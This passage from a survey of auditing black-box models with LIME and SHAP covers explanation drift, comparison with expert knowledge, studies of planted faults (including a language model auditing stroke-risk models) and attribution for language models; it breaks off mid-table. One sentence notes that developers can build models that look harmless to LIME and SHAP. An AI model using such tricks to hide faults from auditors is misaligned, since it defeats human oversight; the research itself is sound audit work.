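Before the outcomes are known, the auditor can check whether the model's attributions have changed since training. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) define such a change as a statistical difference between the SHAP attributions on old and new data. To detect it, they train a second model to tell the two sets of attributions apart. If this model's AUC is about 0.5, it is only guessing, so the attributions have not detectably changed. If the AUC is higher, the second model's weights show which features are behind the change.

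Someone who watches only the outputs can miss such changes. In one of their examples, the black box adds two features. In the training data, the first feature ranges from 0 to 1 and the second from 1 to 2. In the new data, the ranges are swapped. The outputs have the same distribution as before, but the first feature's attributions have risen by 1, from between −0.5 and 0.5 to between 0.5 and 1.5, and the second's have fallen by 1.

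Watching each input separately can also miss a change. Mougan and colleagues trained a model on the product of two unrelated features, then gave it data in which the features had a correlation of 0.2. Tests on each feature alone found no significant change (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60), but tests on the attributions did, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. A test on all the inputs together would also catch this change, but it would raise an alarm even if only a feature that the model ignores had changed.

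They also trained a model on 2014 Californian census data to predict which people commute for more than 20 minutes, then applied it to 2018 data from other places. The attributions changed most in Puerto Rico, mainly because of citizenship status.

The method shows that the model is working on different data, not that it is working badly. In the example with the swapped ranges, the sum may still be exactly right. The opposite case, where the model gets worse but the inputs, outputs and attributions stay the same, is more dangerous. This happens if a recession makes borrowers default more often but their applications look the same. Mougan and colleagues say that their method can't detect this kind of change or predict a loss of accuracy. A later thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025), separates monitoring before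 a prediction is used from monitoring after the outcomes arrive. Attribution drift belongs to the first stage and SHAP on the loss to the second.

Later studies disagree about how useful the signal is. *DriftGuard* (2026) reports that changes in SHAP attributions helped find the causes of drift in supply-chain forecasts and guided repairs better than forecast errors alone. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) are more sceptical in *FMMO*. They added noise to several datasets and checked whether the features with the largest average SHAP attributions stayed the same. On a synthetic dataset, a random forest's AUC fell from about 0.95 to 0.85, but its top five features stayed in the same order.

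Their most striking result concerns COMPAS data and a random forest that predicts reoffending. A false positive here is a person whom the model wrongly expects to reoffend. After Zafar and colleagues disturbed the age and race features, the false positive rates rose sharply:

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Protected | 37.84% | 70.39% |
| Privileged | 10.17% | 36.17% |

Age was not among the top five SHAP features before or after, so the list did not reveal the harm. Zafar and colleagues conclude that an auditor who relied on stable SHAP explanations would have approved the model.

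But that auditor would have been using a very coarse summary. False positive rates can't rise this much unless the model's outputs rise for many people. The attributions have to add up to those outputs, so some attributions must have changed too. A ranking by average attribution size hides the change because it ignores the signs. Counting how many people the model expected to reoffend would have revealed the change without any explanations.

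Zafar and colleagues propose combining SHAP with a global surrogate, a test for changed inputs and an estimate of accuracy based on the model's confidence. If any of them signals a problem, the system calls for an audit. It raised an alert in all 22 of their tests, including one in which the AUC fell only from 87.00% to 86.99%. They acknowledge that it may cause too many false alarms, but they did not test it on unchanged data, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

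Even a reliable signal is more useful if it comes before the model fails. Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, measured this timing, though for models that classify networks of connected points and with a different explanation method from SHAP. Each model gave a set of possible answers that was supposed to include the right one 90% of the time, and failure meant falling short of that rate. They ran each kind of change 30 times. These are the median results for their main signal:

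| Change to the network | Warning before failure |
|---|---|
| Points gradually removed | 13 steps |
| Connections gradually thinned | 9 steps |
| Points removed and others added | 8 steps |
| Connections rerouted through new points | 14 steps too late |
| Sudden loss of the patterns the model used | 1 step too late |
| Harmless change | No alarm |
| Denser background connections | No alarm, but the model failed every time |

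A second signal, which they added after seeing the results, gave a warning in the rerouting case and detected the denser background.

The early warnings depended on the model having a fallback. Each network in the target class could contain two telltale patterns, and the gradual changes removed one of them first. A model that could use either pattern switched to the second, so its explanation changed while its answers were still right. When connections thinned, the median warning for the 18 models with a good fallback came 20.5 steps early. For the other 12, the alarm came 3.5 steps too late. A lender can't assume that its model has a fallback, but it can test for one before deployment by removing a feature and measuring how much accuracy remains.

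### Comparing attributions with expert knowledge

Experts can check whether an attribution has the sign and rough size they expect. Ideally, they write down their expectations before they see the attributions, because afterwards it is easy to invent a reason for almost any result. A loan officer might write that missed payments should lower the score a lot, savings should raise it, and the day of the week should make no difference.

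A consistent pattern over many cases is stronger evidence than one odd attribution. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, a medical review, says that if a model relies across all patients on features that conflict with established physiology, that is a signal about the model's quality. *Explainability in action* compares healthcare models' attributions with risk factors from the medical literature, but calls this only a qualitative check. No clinicians reviewed the results, and the study claims no clinical validity for them.

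The sign of an attribution can depend on the background data, so a surprising sign may come from the explanation rather than the model. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the black box x₁ − x₂², with a target value of 4 for x₂. Raising x₂ from there always lowers the output. The attribution of x₂ is the average of x₂² in the background data minus 16:

| Background values of x₂ | Average of x₂² | Attribution of x₂ |
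|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 2 to 5 | 13 | −3 |
| Evenly spread from 2 to 8 | 28 | +12 |

An expert who knows that x₂ is harmful would accept the first explanation and reject the second, although the model is the same.

Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, found that such mismatches are common. They simulated data in which each feature had a known linear effect on the outcome, trained accurate models, and compared the LIME and SHAP explanations with the true effects. The explanations often disagreed with the true effects in sign and ranking, and the disagreement grew with the number of features.

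For SHAP, they suggest converting each attribution to a slope, as LEAF does. In the example above, this gives −3 / 0.5 = −6 for the first background and 12 / (−1) = −12 for the second. Both now have the right sign, and the true slope of −8 lies between them. However, the conversion is still unreliable for values close to the average.

Many researchers mistake explanations of a model for explanations of the world. Ragodos and colleagues examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% treated the explanations as facts about the data. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues warn against a similar mistake. SHAP shows which features inform the model's predictions, but not what a decision maker should change to get a better outcome. If people who receive many reminder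 letters often default, a model may correctly predict a higher risk of default for them, but sending fewer letters won't make anyone repay.

The size of an attribution can also mislead an expert. *Pitfalls to Avoid when Interpreting Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) lists dependent features, interactions and models that generalise badly among the common causes of wrong conclusions. For example, if income and savings rise together, the model may rely almost entirely on one, and the other will look strangely unimportant.

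When an attribution surprises an expert, the auditor can narrow down the source by changing the feature directly and then looking at real outcomes:

| What the auditor finds | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| The output moves as the expert expected | The explanation, especially its background data |
| The output moves the surprising way, but real outcomes don't | The model |
| The output and the real outcomes both move the surprising way | The expert's belief, or the way the records came about |

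The last row is the hardest to resolve. Suppose a lender used to approve applicants without savings only if they had very secure jobs, but its records don't include job security. Past borrowers without savings may have repaid more often than the rest. A model trained on these records would then count a lack of savings in an applicant's favor, and so would an outcome model trained on them. The relationship would fail as soon as the lender approved people without savings more freely. New cases can expose this kind of error, and medical researchers have tested some models' surprising relationships on later patients. A loan officer who remembers the old approval rule could explain the relationship straight away.

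## Does the check find real faults?

LIME and SHAP have helped people find faults that researchers planted in models, mostly when the fault was easy to see or people were told where to look. Results are less encouraging for faults that nobody suspects, although many of those tests used other explanation methods. In nearly all of this work, the clue came from an attribution or from querying the model directly. Few studies have tested whether a large gap also points to a fault.

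### The first tests with people

In the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photos chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

The researchers then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. The classifier got eight right but misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations.

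| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the experiment had no comparison group. Both mistakes were consistent with the classifier relying on snow, so some students might have noticed this by looking at the photos again. The students also never saw a reliable classifier, so nobody knows whether LIME's explanations would have made them distrust that one too.

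A larger experiment used two classifiers that sort newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The first learned from the original posts and picked up accidents of the data. For example, the word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Before training the second classifier, the researchers removed many words of this kind. They then tested both on websites about the two subjects:

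| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on websites |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The worse of the two classifiers scored higher on the held-out posts. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited people online who knew something about religion but were not machine-learning experts, 100 for each version of the experiment. Each person saw six posts, with up to six important words marked for each classifier, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. People chose well with both LIME and a simpler method that removes words one at a time, but they did better with LIME. They also did better when the posts were selected to cover many different important words than when they were selected at random.

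Other recruits then repaired the worse classifier by marking words it shouldn't use. Three rounds took just under 11 minutes of people's time in total and made the classifier much more accurate on the websites.

These faults were easy to recognise once an explanation showed them. A person needs no training to see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism. Ribeiro and colleagues assumed the same ease of recognition in a simulated version of the experiment, where the simulated user distrusted every artificial feature that appeared in an explanation. A real user can do this only if they can tell from the explanation that a feature is bad.

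### Debugging tests

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted several kinds of bug in image classifiers and tried 15 explanation methods on them, including LIME and Kernel SHAP. They compared the explanations as images, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

The methods did best when the fault was a misleading background. The researchers pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a classifier on these images. It could tell sky from bamboo 97% of the time with no animal in the picture, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. An ideal explanation would highlight only the background. LIME's explanations scored 0.59 for similarity to that ideal, and Kernel SHAP's scored 0.58. Against a looser ideal, which allowed some parts of the background to matter more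 than others, LIME scored 0.88 and Kernel SHAP scored 0.78.

Wrong labels were much harder to find. The researchers flipped 10% of the labels in the training data, then compared the explanation of a mislabelled photo with the one from a model trained with the right label. For every method, the two explanations were alike, with similarities between 0.73 and 0.99, so an auditor could not have picked out the mislabelled photos this way.

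The third test bears on unusual inputs. Adebayo and colleagues gave pictures of clothes to models that had learned to classify something else, and compared the explanations with those from a model trained on clothes. They measured how similar the explanations looked and whether they ranked the pixels in the same order:

| What the model had learned | LIME, similarity | LIME, rank correlation | Kernel SHAP, similarity | Kernel SHAP, rank correlation |
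|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Birds and dogs | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| General photographs | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.38 | −0.05 |

The rankings were almost unrelated, yet some of the pictures looked fairly similar, especially for the model of birds and dogs. An explanation can therefore look reasonable even if the model has never seen anything like the input. To detect this problem with rank correlations, an auditor needs a suitable model to compare with, and usually doesn't have one.

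Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw explanations from three gradient-based methods, not LIME or SHAP, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each classifier for sale. The median was 3 or 4 for a sound classifier, depending on the method, and 2 or 3 for one that relied on the image background. Most testers noticed that the explanations of the second classifier did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended it anyway. Classifiers trained on wrong labels received medians of 1 or 2, mainly because the testers could see that the predictions were wrong.

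All of these bugs imitate accidents, but a developer can also deliberately build a model that looks harmless to LIME and SHAP.

### Faults that nobody suspects

The testers in the earlier study knew what a dog looks like. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when a model relies on a shortcut that the user has no reason to suspect. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photos of dogs. Before training, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class as the shortcut.

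To confirm that each model had learned its shortcut, the researchers added the shortcut to other images. A model counted as relying on the shortcut if adding it switched the model's answer to the matching class more than 85% of the time. For a sound model, the figure had to be below 10%.

The study covered four attribution methods that use a network's internals, a method that tests concepts chosen by the user (TCAV), and one that ranks training images by their influence. The attribution methods highlighted the tag when the test image contained it. On the hand X-rays, their explanations of the faulty model scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to a picture of the tag alone. But explanations of the sound model, which ignored the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61. For one method on the dog photos, explanations of the sound model scored higher than those of the faulty one, 0.76 against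 0.71. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

The researchers then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5 for deployment. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. Half of the groups heard in advance about possible shortcuts. These are the median ratings for the faulty classifier:

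| Explanation shown | Not told about shortcuts | Told about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad, an attribution method | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people somewhat more cautious, since every median with an explanation is below the median without one. But a score of 3 is neutral, and only people who had heard about the shortcuts and used TCAV rejected the classifier. TCAV requires the user to name the concept to test.

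LIME and Kernel SHAP might do better with the tag, because they cover parts of the image and record how the output changes. If the model ignores the tag, covering it should change the output little. They would probably struggle with the blur because, like a sepia tone, it is spread over many patches. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all kinds of explanation method on unknown shortcuts. It concludes that some may be effective, which is a more hopeful conclusion than that of Adebayo and colleagues.

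A newer experiment supports the worry about false alarms. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) put a faint watermark on photos of cats and dogs. In one training set, it appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so a model could use it as a shortcut. In another, it appeared on half of each, and in a third, on none. Models trained on the first set did use the shortcut, as their AUC fell from 0.92 when the watermark was informative to 0.79 when it appeared equally often on cats and dogs.

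The researchers then used five methods to explain each model's output on the same photos with and without the watermark. One was Gradient SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks that uses the model's gradients. With every method, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance, regardless of which set the model was trained on. Models trained without any watermarked photos gave the area more importance than the other models did.

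Among models from the first two training sets only, the presence of the watermark explained 68% of the variation in Gradient SHAP importance between photos, while whether the model had learned the shortcut explained 2%. Reversing the colour scale, so that dark pixels had high values, made the watermarked area less important than the same area without a watermark. The explanations therefore depended heavily on the pixel values. Clark and colleagues did not test LIME or Kernel SHAP, which may be less sensitive to brightness.

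In *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested LIME and SHAP on synthetic data. After training, they added a feature that tracked the model's output but had played no part in what the model learned. Both methods tended to give it credit. This is surprising, because a feature the model ignores should get an attribution of about zero if the methods draw its replacement values independently. Perhaps the trained models responded slightly to the new feature, in which case some credit was correct.

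This study's error measure is also debatable. It penalises an explanation when a feature's attribution and the model's output change together after the feature changes, but a faithful attribution would often change with the output.

### Data scientists using SHAP

Professionals also miss faults that their tools display. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists examine an income model. Five used SHAP, and six used a model that people can read directly, with one curve per feature. The researchers had built in six common problems. For example, they changed the age to 38 for 10% of the people with high incomes, as if someone had filled in missing ages with the average. The model then predicted unusually high incomes for people aged 38.

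The participants answered questions that pointed towards each problem, such as how age related to income. They got credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, but still noticed only 2.5 of the six problems on average:

| Problem | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| Data too old for use today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples to see how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| Missing ages filled in with 38 | 4 of 11 |
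| The same information in two features | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories for working hours | 3 of 11 |
| One category under several names | 1 of 11 |

Participants' average confidence that they understood the charts was 5.6 out of 7. Some used the charts to explain away what should have worried them. One participant ran a separate test on age, found that the result agreed with SHAP, and concluded "All's good!" The two agreed because SHAP had correctly described the model, which had been trained on bad data.

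Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed about half of them scrambled charts, in which the least important features appeared as the most important. The scrambled charts lowered their confidence that the model was reasonable, but did not significantly change how ready they thought it was for deployment or how many of them voiced suspicions. About two-thirds of all ratings in the survey favoured deployment.

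Only 5.6% of participants could accurately say what the score meant in a chart explaining one prediction, and another 16.4% were partly right. People with more machine-learning experience read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model. Training might therefore help, though some experienced participants still made mistakes.

### An audit of clinical models

The most complete recent test, reported in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026), replaced the human auditor with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It could query 32 models, 24 of which had a planted flaw. GPT-6 Astra wrote long formulas as surrogates instead of using LIME or SHAP explanations, and it did not find the flaws from the size of the gap. The study is still useful here because it shows what an auditor can find by sending inputs and reading outputs.

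The data came from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients. Liu and Yang trained four kinds of model (logistic regression, a readable additive model, boosted trees and a neural network) on the 11,749 patients who joined first. Each kind predicted two outcomes, death within six months and death or dependency at six months, which gave eight clean models. They then made three faulty copies of each:

- **A subgroup with too low a risk.** The copy subtracted 1.0 from the log-odds for patients who met two or three conditions, such as being over 75 with atrial fibrillation. This turns a risk of 50% into 27%.
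- **A reversed risk factor.** A factor known to raise the risk lowered it instead.
- **An implausible step.** The log-odds jumped up or down by 1.0 at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or time since the stroke began.

GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times, without knowing which ones had flaws. It could run code that queried the model but could not see the model's internals. A typical audit took 16 minutes. Liu and Yang set the rules for judging before the audits and had a program apply them. They wrote an ordinary audit script for comparison.

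| Planted flaw | AI audits that found it | Models in which the script found it |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Reversed factor | 21 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Step | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Total | 69 of 72 | 24 of 24 |

The three audits that missed the fault were all of the same model, which had the smallest reversal. Repeated audits of a model always agreed, so the result is based on 24 separate cases, and the 95% interval for the success rate is 80% to 99%.

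The script had an advantage because the people who wrote it knew the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors. GPT-6 Astra had to supply that medical knowledge itself. But its instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for, so the study doesn't show whether it would find a kind they didn't name.

GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems, 1,132 in all, of which the program could check 1,089. To pass, a reported step or subgroup had to shift the log-odds by at least 0.25 on average, and a reported reversal had to be visible in the factor's average effect. A report that matched the planted flaw also passed. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail, but 60% did. They later sorted the failures by what they could find in the models:

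| Result | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Present, but smaller than the threshold | 412 | 38% |
| Present for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Most of the failed reports described something real but small. Nearly all of those in the second row described steps in the two kinds of model whose outputs naturally change in steps. Their median size was 0.15, enough to move a risk of 50% to about 54%. Liu and Yang set no minimum size for this row, and some steps were under 0.05.

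The order of the problems on a list was a better guide to whether a model had a serious flaw than their number. Audits of clean models listed 17.3 problems on average, compared with 10.0 for faulty ones, and 21 of the 24 audits of clean models listed at least one. The planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful audits, while the first problem passed the check in only six of the 24 audits of clean models. An auditor could therefore save much of the work by checking the first item on each list with a few more queries. However, three-quarters of these models had a planted flaw. Where faults are rarer, a larger share of the confirmed problems would be harmless.

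The surrogates matched the models very closely, with an average R-squared of 0.976 on the log-odds, against 0.959 for a simpler additive surrogate built by an analyst. They used a median of 128 terms, far too many for a doctor to take in at a glance. Since 24 of the 32 models were faulty, the surrogates must have copied most of the faults. High fidelity therefore went together with finding the flaws, which is the opposite of treating a large gap between surrogate and model as the alarm. Access to the internals of the two clean neural networks raised R-squared only from 0.947 to 0.951.

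Liu and Yang also asked for relationships in the clean models that a doctor would not expect, then tested them on patients who joined the trial later. A relationship held if it had the predicted direction in the new patients and its 95% interval excluded zero. They compared the results with a regression scan, which searches the training data directly, and with random pairs of features:

| Source | Held, as proposed | Held, after a first check on the training data |
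|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68 of 601 (11%) | 34 of 103 (33%) |
| Regression scan | 28 of 101 (28%) | 25 of 82 (30%) |
| Random pairs | 20 of 348 (6%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |

The scan's list was shorter and contained only its strongest candidates, so the last column gives a fairer comparison, and there the two do about equally well. Most of the surprising relationships that GPT-6 Astra found in the models did not hold up in later patients. An auditor who finds an unexpected relationship in a model should therefore suspect noise before suspecting a medical discovery.

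The study used one language model and one public dataset, which GPT-6 Astra may have known from its training. All but one of the planted faults were large, and GPT-6 Astra missed the small one, so its success rate on subtle faults could be much lower.

### Is a large gap a warning?

None of these experiments tests whether cases with larger LIME or SHAP gaps are more likely to involve model errors, unusual inputs or faults. Few studies seem to have tested this. Recent work on the gap mostly uses it to grade explanations. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* treats high fidelity as a sign that an explanation is trustworthy, Shrestha and colleagues use the average gap to compare explanation methods, and Burger uses it to decide how far to rely on a surrogate. Eshbaugh's housing experiment comes closer, and its result is discouraging, because the surrogate fitted about as well as usual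 where the network's error was largest, although it was not a local surrogate.

A calculation shows what the gap could reveal about the three flaws in the stroke models. It assumes that the clean model is additive on the log-odds scale, and that LIME fits log-odds, keeps every feature and uses many perturbations. LIME's mild distance weights make little difference here. The calculation also assumes that the subgroup consists of patients who have both of two unrelated conditions, each affecting 30% of patients. The subgroup is then about 9% of patients, within the range that Liu and Yang used.

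| Planted flaw | Extra gap in LIME, in log-odds | Extra gap on SHAP's coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed yes-or-no factor | None | None |
| Step in the middle of a bin | About 0.5 for patients in that bin | None |
| Subgroup with two conditions | 0.49 for its members, 0.21 for patients with one condition, 0.09 for the rest | Up to half as large |

Reversing a factor changes the sign of one term in the sum, and a surrogate can reproduce the new sign just as easily. Only someone who knows the medicine would notice the reversal, by looking at the attribution. SHAP can also reproduce a step exactly, because a step in one feature is still a single contribution to the sum. LIME misses the step only for patients whose value falls in the bin that contains it.

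The subgroup is the most promising case. LIME's error for each patient is the planted shift of 1.0 multiplied by one factor per condition, which is 0.7 if the patient has the condition and 0.3 if not. Members of the subgroup, who have both conditions, therefore have an error of 0.49, more than five times the 0.09 for patients with neither.

Even that signal could be hard to see in a complex model. The analyst's additive surrogate differed from the neural networks' log-odds by 0.30 on average across clean and faulty copies, so an extra 0.49 would not always stand out. For the logistic regressions, the difference was only 0.08, so the same flaw would be much more obvious.

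Liu and Yang have published their models, code and list of planted flaws, so a direct test would take little work. Someone could calculate the LIME gap for every patient in every faulty model and measure how well it separates the patients affected by the flaw from the rest. The clean models would show how many false alarms to expect. The test should also include simpler warning signs, such as a patient's distance from the training records, because the gap is worth calculating only if it reveals faults that the simpler signs miss.

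## Does the check work on language models?

An auditor can run the check on a language model, but must first turn the model's text into a number, and a simple sum often predicts that number badly. A language model receives a text (the prompt) and writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a list of probabilities. The features are parts of the prompt, such as words, sentences or whole documents. A perturbation is the prompt with some parts masked (deleted or replaced with a placeholder).

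### Turning an answer into a number

If the auditor can see the token probabilities, the usual approach is to hold the original answer fixed and calculate how probable it is under each masked prompt. The model writes nothing new and only scores the old answer:

p(answer) = p(first token) × p(second token, given the first) × …

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) converts this probability to log-odds and fits a linear surrogate. In one example, Meta's Llama-3-8B answered a question about Antarctic weather from a text of 98 sentences. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each alone. A linear surrogate fitted to only 32 masked prompts therefore predicted the log-odds well.

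The scale can decide whether there is a gap at all. Suppose an answer draws on two passages, each of which adds 3 to its log-odds. A linear surrogate fitted with equal weights to all four maskings gives these results:

| | Log-odds | Probability | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither passage kept | −4 | 0.02 | −4.02 |
| Either one kept | −1 | 0.27 | −1.31 |
| Both kept | 2 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
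| Estimate for both | 2 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| Gap for both | 0 | −0.09 | +0.38 |

The model is the same in every column, but the gap is zero on one scale, negative on another and positive on the third. The last estimate is also impossible, since a log probability of 0.25 would mean a probability of 1.28.

Many commercial models return only text, without probabilities. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) handles this by having the model answer each masked prompt and scoring how similar the new answer is to the original answer. One score compares embeddings of the two answers. Another uses a separate model to estimate the log-odds that the original answer implies the new one. Some of these scores led to explanations much like those based on probabilities.

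A similarity score can still miss an important change in the output. "The bank should approve the loan" and "The bank should not approve the loan" share almost all their words, so an embedding may place them close together. The gap would then be small even if masking part of the input reversed the decision.

Both kinds of number measure how firmly the model sticks to its original answer, not whether that answer is right.

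### When the same prompt gives different answers

Most services draw tokens at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. At a temperature of zero, the model should always pick the most probable token, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services still give varying answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the answers can change with the number of prompts processed together and with the number and version of the graphics chips. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, are especially sensitive because a tiny rounding difference early on can change the rest of the chain.

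This randomness can break SHAP's guarantee that the attributions add up to the output. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, trace the problem to the Shapley formula, which uses the value of each coalition more than once. With two prompt parts, A and B, the formula adds half the value of "A alone" to A's attribution and subtracts the other half from B's. If the model returns 0.7 for "A alone" the first time and 0.5 the second, the two halves don't cancel, and noise alone creates a gap of 0.1 at the target.

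Storing the first result for each coalition and reusing it restores the exact sum, but Naudot and colleagues warn that this can make the model look less random than it is. Averaging several answers per coalition gives steadier attributions but doesn't guarantee the exact sum. Scoring a fixed answer avoids random draws, so only the rounding differences remain.

Noise also limits how well any surrogate can fit the scores. Suppose the scores have a variance of 0.04 across masked prompts and 0.01 across repeats of the same masked prompt. Even a perfect surrogate could then reach an R-squared of only 1 − 0.01/0.04, or 0.75, on single answers. An auditor who skips the repeats might attribute the remaining 0.25 to the model's behaviour rather than to noise.

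### Too many maskings

The number of possible maskings doubles with each added part, as it does with SHAP's coalitions. Each masking requires a query, and queries to a large model are slow and expensive.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues need few queries because an answer usually depends on only a handful of sentences, which suits the lasso. Monteiro Paes and colleagues limit queries to a multiple of the number of parts, such as ten times as many, and start with large parts, splitting only the important ones. For a text of 50 sentences with 20 words each, scoring every word would take 10,000 queries at that rate. Scoring the sentences takes 500. Splitting the top three into words then gives 107 parts (60 words and the other 47 sentences), which take another 1,070 queries.

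Other methods query the black box less often, but their explanations are less closely tied to its behavior. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) gets its probabilities from an open model that stands in for the closed one, so an unexpected result may come from the stand-in. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train a surrogate on many of a model's prompts and answers, then use it to explain new answers without further queries. They describe these explanations as observational because they reflect which sentences tend to go together, not the effect of removing one.

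### SPEX and ProxySPEX

An additive surrogate can't represent a phrase like "never fails" in the review "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" turns the sentence from praise into criticism, but only because "fails" is still there. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use a surrogate with terms for groups of words:

estimate = Σ F(k) × (−1)^(number of parts in group k that the masking keeps)

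Here F(k) is the weight of group k. A term changes sign each time another part of its group is removed. The term for {never, fails} therefore has one sign when both words are present or both are missing, and the opposite sign when only one is present. This roughly matches how the two words combine in meaning.

There are as many possible groups as maskings, so SPEX assumes that only a few matter. It chooses its masks using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages sent over noisy channels. This lets it find the groups with large effects without trying every group. It still needs 31,488 queries for a 100-word prompt at the main setting.

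Kang and colleagues tested the surrogates on 10,000 random maskings of each prompt. The sentiment task used DistilBERT, a small language model trained here to classify film reviews. The other two tasks used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. DROP asks questions that require counting or arithmetic on a paragraph, and HotpotQA asks questions that require facts from several articles. The table gives the average R-squared:

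| Task | Length of text | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Sentiment | 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 | −3.94 |
| Sentiment | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

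SPEX beat LIME in every comparison, but by much less on the longest texts, where it also left 29% to 45% of the variation unexplained. Methods that list every pair or triple of parts sometimes did slightly better than SPEX on HotpotQA, but they become too slow as the text grows.

SHAP predicted worse than a constant guess in all but one row. The test puts SHAP at a disadvantage, because SHAP's sum has to match the output on the full and the empty prompt, and the random maskings are close to neither. In a 100-word prompt, about 96% of them keep between 40 and 60 words. These scores therefore don't measure how well any surrogate fits near the original prompt, where an auditor would usually look for a gap.

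*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes equally good predictions with about a tenth of the queries. When a large group of parts matters, the smaller groups inside it usually matter too, and boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, learn this pattern well. ProxySPEX fits such trees to the model's outputs on masked prompts and then extracts the group terms from them. A 100-word prompt takes about 1,300 to 5,300 queries, depending on the setting.

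On average, ProxySPEX predicted the model's output on held-out maskings about 15% to 25% better than an additive lasso surrogate. The tests covered the same three tasks and a fourth, matching images to captions with CLIP. The main text and the appendix name different Llama models for DROP and HotpotQA, so it is unclear which models those results are for. ProxySPEX does worse when a large group of inputs matters but the smaller groups inside it don't. A follow-up, *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026), calculates Shapley-style interactions directly from the trees, which takes less computation.

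These surrogates predict well but are hard to read. ProxySPEX needs around 200 terms to keep its accuracy on the sentiment and image tasks, and both research teams say interactions are hard for people to interpret. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) adds that researchers have tried SPEX on only a handful of datasets. It also questions one of the main tests, which compared SPEX's interactions with sentences that people had marked as relevant. The marks only list the relevant sentences, so they can't confirm that the model combines those sentences the way SPEX describes.

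### What a gap can mean here

Once the auditor has settled on a scale, a gap on a masked prompt has three likely explanations:

| Explanation | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Random answers | Send the same masked prompt many times and compare the spread with the gap |
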